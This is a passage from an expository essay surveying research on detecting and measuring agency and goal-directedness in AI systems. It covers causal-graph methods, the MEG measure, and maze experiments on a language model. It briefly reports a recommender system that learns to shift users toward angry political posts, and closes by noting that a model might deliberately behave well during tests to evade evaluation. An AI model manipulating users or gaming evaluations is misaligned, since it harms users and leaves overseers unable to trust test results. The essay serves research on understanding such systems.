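Whether it is gone depends on how the designers obtained the user model. Suppose, using invented figures, that users click on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of angry political posts, but that after weeks of seeing angry political posts they click on 40% of them. A model trained on records of these users predicts 40% for political posts, so the system shows those. If angry posts didn't change people, the model would predict 20% and the system would show gardening posts. The system's policy therefore responds to how its posts change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as influencing them in a goal-directed way. A model of how the original user would react predicts 20% in both cases, so the system shows gardening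 posts whether or not angry posts change people.

The same game graph fits both models. Everitt and colleagues had stated the condition that the model must predict what the original user would click on, but only in their text. Designers might meet this condition by training the model on how many clicks each post would receive if offered individually. In the graph with mechanism variables, the unsafe case has an extra arrow, from the way people's opinions change to the way the system's utility depends on the user model. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an analysis of incentives based on a game graph only if no mechanism except a policy responds to other mechanisms.

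### Partners who look like one agent

The procedure itself fails on assistance games, in which a robot helps a person who knows her own preferences. The robot doesn't know them in advance and learns about them by watching her act, but the two share a single utility. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it merges the person and the robot into one agent.

This does not contradict the theorem, because a shared utility violates the first assumption. But the exception is awkward for a method meant to help with safety, where it matters whether the human or the robot made a decision. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 draws the right arrows here and that the error is in the grouping. A possible fix, which they leave to later work, is to check whether the policies in a group depend on each other in a circle. If they do, the group may contain more than one agent.

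Algorithm 2 can miss an agent entirely, labelling its decision and utility as chance events. This can happen when the agent's decision affects its own utility only through another agent's policy. For example, a diner's tip benefits only the waiter, but a habit of tipping well may lead the waiter to give better service. The theorem's assumptions exclude agents that plan in this way, although people often do.

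### Thermostats, frozen policies and ants

Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

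"Discovering Agents" also concludes that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training is over, because the policy is frozen and will not change if the system's actions begin to have different effects. Training the system again in the altered environment would produce a different policy, so the training process as a whole is an agent. "Agents and Devices" (2018) counted AlphaGo's policy network as an agent because the goal of winning described it so briefly. Under the later account the network is not an agent, because if the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, it would keep playing for the larger one.

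A language model's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed, however. MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from the prompt, the text a user gives them. A model that avoids a command after being told that the command now deletes files has adapted without retraining, and might well pass the test on its own.

Including the creation process makes the category very wide. A rubber plug that somebody cut to fit a pipe would have been larger if the pipe had been wider, so the plug and its maker together form an agent, although the maker does all the adapting. Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' post, pointed out that most readers think of agents as physical systems and may find it highly counterintuitive to call a system combined with its history an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit in the paper that having to consider the history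 may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Ryan Carey, one of Everitt's co-authors on *Agent Incentives*, raised harder cases in the comments. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. He also asked whether an ant goes into battle because something inside it represents the aim of saving its queen and, if so, how accurate its expectations about the battle must be for that to count. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

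Everitt replied that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", and the ant likewise inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. This answers Carey's question about the reflex, but it gives little evidence about the ant's beliefs, since evolution could have produced the same behaviour in an ant that represents nothing. Everitt hoped to address that point later with a notion of "proper agents", whose agency is not merely inherited. A human would be one, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not quite qualify.

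The 2023 post by MacDermott and colleagues, including Everitt, suggests a way to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat within a minute, but a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur. An experimenter could measure how fast a system adapts by changing mechanisms for different lengths of time. A person would respond to a change that lasted an afternoon, but a spinal reflex might need one that lasted thousands of generations.

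## Objections, replies and a measure in degrees (2022–2026)

The causal test depends on whether one mechanism variable responds to another, so somebody has to decide beforehand which variables are mechanisms. Carey, a member of the working group, also raised this problem in the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Mechanisms are separated from everything else in a diagram but not in a physical system such as an ant, and Carey doubted that there is any general way to tell which part of such a system is the policy. This is harder still because an action's effects come after the action, so a policy can respond only to something that represents them in advance, such as a memory of earlier attempts. It is unclear what should count as a representation.

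### Sorting the variables

Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, and thought the paper should have drawn more attention to its Appendix B, which derives the division from a repeated game. The game is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing their odds. In an example with invented numbers, the player tries machine A first, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches to machine B. If A pays 80% of the time, the player chooses A in the second round with probability 0.8. If an experimenter lowers A's odds to 20% in both rounds, that probability falls to 0.2.

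The odds affect the second choice only through the first payout. Kenton and colleagues remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the odds to the second-round policy. They then merge the two rounds' odds into one variable and the two policies into another, so an experimenter who sets either variable sets it in both rounds. From this graph, their algorithms correctly identify the choice as a decision and the payout as a utility.

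Ordinary variables take a new value in every round, while mechanisms carry over between rounds. This rule is useful for anything that repeats, but it doesn't help with a choice that somebody makes only once. It also assumes that policies stay fixed during a round. In a long critique of "Discovering Agents", Roman Leventov pointed out that people can drop a policy after a single event, and that others who know this will plan for it. Arrows should then run from ordinary variables to mechanisms, but Algorithm 1 stops with an error if it finds such an arrow.

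Another forum reader described a case where the sorting seems to determine the answer. A program in a three-square world has learned to go wherever it sees cheese, though it has only ever found cheese on the left. When the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right, the program goes right. It has adapted if its policy is its tendency to go left or right, but if its policy is the fixed rule that connects what it sees to where it goes, nothing has changed and the program is not an agent.

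### An experiment that is possible in principle

Leventov's larger charge was that the paper offers no valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. If nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and people can observe it only through the ordinary variable it controls, a modeller can imagine it to be anything. A video site, for instance, can record a viewer's clicks but cannot reset the tastes behind them. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise modellers to make sure they know how to measure and set every mechanism.

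Everitt had called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant", but admitted that this was slightly too strong, since "Discovering Agents" refers to experiments on real systems. Everitt's defence, that somebody could run the experiment in principle, is fair for the mouse or the actor-critic system, where it is clear what the experimenter would change. It is weaker for the viewer's tastes, because nobody can describe the experiment, so appealing to it does not make the argument more definite.

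The reader with the cheese-seeking program had other complaints:

- The method has no degrees. A system that adapts in one rare situation gets the same label as a person.
- It has no place for agents inside other agents, such as the employees of a firm, because it sorts decisions into separate groups.
- It assumes that agents switch to their best policies as soon as a mechanism changes, with no period of learning.
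- It needs convenient variables. If each variable is the colour of one place in a simulated world, no variable stays with an agent that walks around.

The complaint about learning is only partly right. Kenton and colleagues measure policies after learning has settled, though they concede that complete precision would take infinitely many games. But two learners that keep reacting to each other may never settle, leaving no final policy to measure.

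### Dependence on the frame

The last complaint concerns what Kenton and colleagues call the frame, the choice of variables with which to describe a system. They accept that the results depend on it, and illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer that a workshop makes from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. Three modellers who include different variables get different answers:

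| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer would draw a different blueprint. The second modeller has no variable for the blueprint and sees only that a different thermometer gets made, so the thermometer looks like the decision. None of the three modellers is wrong, because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, and the designer did choose a blueprint that would produce it.

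But all three modellers find an agent. Kenton expected this to hold generally, and wrote under the post that merging variables might change the number of agents, or which variables are decisions, but probably not whether there is any agency. The paper says, more cautiously, that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers agents.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Its sixteen authors, all but one at Google DeepMind, include Jonathan Richens, who also worked on "Discovering Agents". They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice by the observer. A person's boundary may or may not include the stick in their hand. A broken thermostat that always sets the room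 to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action, and claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not. The thermometer example does not show this, because only the roles change, but the cheese-seeking program comes closer to doing so.

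Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if their argument succeeds, dependence on a frame need not make agency arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has worked out a similar conversion for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations, which is close to Dennett's original position.

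### Wide adaptation requires a causal model

Members of the working group had meanwhile begun to treat agency as a matter of degree. Their 2023 post suggested measuring how fast a system adapts. Systems also differ in how many kinds of change they can cope with. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it chooses well under a large enough set of changes to that environment.

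An invented example shows the idea behind the proof. A forecaster says "rain" or "dry" and scores 1 point for being right. The natural chance of rain is 0.3, but an experimenter with a rain machine announces that it will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which exceeds one half when q exceeds 2/7. A perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" at that point, so anyone who observes the switch can work backwards to the 0.3. Richens and Everitt repeat this with many mixtures of changes to recover the whole causal graph and its probabilities, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

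This gives the 2022 definition more content, since a system that adapts widely must have information about what causes what. But the proof shows only that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies, not what form the information takes inside the agent. It also covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as forecasting or classifying images. It does not cover the mouse on ice, whose choice affects where it lands.

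### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, again including Everitt, return to prediction. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's actions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and heads for it 80% of the time. Many policies have that success rate, such as always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right. To avoid extra assumptions, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy with a given success rate, which here means succeeding 80% of the time on each side. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the term "maximum entropy".

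For a single choice, such a policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how strongly the mouse pursues the goal. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, then β = ln 2 gives weights of 2 and 1/2, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. MEG uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)

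For this mouse, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the second is ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

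If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses the variables it might concern, searches through utility functions over them, and keeps the highest score.

The 2018 method treated all mistakes as equally likely, whereas MEG assumes that worse ones are rarer. More importantly, MEG compares the goal's predictions with chance rather than with a rule's predictions. It can therefore score a single choice between two options, where the 2018 formula stays at one half. But it also gives a working thermostat the maximum score, even though a simple rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well.

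Unlike terminal edges, MEG also does not separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. They consider this an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for its results.

### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it upward. At each step, the agent receives a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 on any other square.

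The first experiment tested an otherwise optimal agent that sometimes acted at random. When it did so 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 when a neural network searched for the best-fitting goal. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero.

In the second, the agent always acted optimally, but they made the task easier by adding goal squares:

| Length of goal region | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
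|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say that the score for the true goal falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. This is broadly right, but the score rises again at the end. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true goal does.

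In the first row, the search found a goal that scored lower than the true one, so the search can miss the best one. The score for the true goal drops from 37.8 to 2.4 when only a tenth of the moves are random. This is probably because random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, while under MEG's model, an agent that cares about its reward is most careful there. The measure may therefore badly underrate an agent that is clumsy but determined.

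### MEG against the causal test

Everitt and MacDermott, who had both worked on "Discovering Agents", criticise it in their new paper. Their main criticism is a sharper version of Carey's. The examples of the mouse that sees the cheese and the mouse on ice have the same causal structure: one variable affects the mouse's behaviour, and that variable and the behaviour both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. The 2022 algorithms find an agent if the modeller labels the relevant variables as mechanisms but not if they are labelled as ordinary variables, whereas MEG gives the same score under either labelling.

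MacDermott and colleagues add that MEG comes in degrees, that it treats a utility as an observer's hypothesis and not as a variable already in the model, and that people can compute it. They concede that its score may not hold in new circumstances, which is its main drawback. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different places. A false goal can also predict well as long as it happens to coincide with the true one. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions, which the causal test also uses, might solve this.

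The choice of variables remains a problem too. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would tell us little. If the observer leaves out the variable the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may take too long in large environments.

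### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a definition based on optimal behaviour would count three of their technical examples as goal-directed. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none, so every strategy, including wandering at random, is optimal. In the second, a stone craves cheese but cannot move. In the third, a mouse heading for a black hole ends up in it whichever way it goes.

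MEG scores all three at zero, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict behaviour better than chance when every policy earns the same utility. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard accept the zero score for the missing cheese, but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed". This is true only in the sense that all of them give equally little evidence of a goal.

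Their conceptual objections are stronger. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it? An experimenter could answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese for something else, but would first have to think of the alternatives. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this by saying that MEG measures the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

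Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that respond to each other's moves, and say that the resulting loop in the graph makes the calculation intractable. The loop is partly an artefact of their example, in which the mice observe each other's decisions while making them simultaneously. If each mouse saw only the other's previous move, the graph would have no loop. But each mouse's best policy would still depend on the other's, and MEG does not account for this.

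The title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper overstates what follows from its arguments, because two observers who agree on the variables and the environment will calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard soften their position near the end and accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents.

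They are also sceptical of looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This test covered only raw weights, and a network's activity while it runs may be easier to interpret.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined such activity in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI with public weights. They gave it a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made 3,000 runs in mazes of five sizes and six wall densities. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% with no inner walls to 67% in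 the densest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

Some mazes also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs. They do not present it this way, but this result is close to the 2022 test, because the model's behaviour changed when the key no longer led to the goal, even though its parameters were frozen. The model still favoured the key somewhat. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

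The model's mistakes in the harder mazes could mean that it was not pursuing the goal, or that it was pursuing it with a wrong idea of where things were, and behaviour alone does not show which. The same problem arose with the moved balloon, where the 2018 formula wrongly classified a misinformed agent as a device. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average across conditions, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map.

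Some of those matches must be coincidences, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map. Overall, the true map predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 83%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the true map did, although this looser standard also makes matches easier to get.

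They also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity. This worked only when they altered all layers at once. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probe had decoded the map had no effect. So the probe may have found information that the model contains but does not use in that form to choose moves.

Another way to separate ability from motivation is to measure ability first, as Everitt and others did in a 2025 evaluation of language models. They estimated each model's abilities in controlled settings, then compared its behaviour on a larger task with the best those abilities allowed. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it would not expose a model that deliberately behaves well during tests. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as another reason to examine the internals, though their own experiment does not test for it because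 they told the model its goal.
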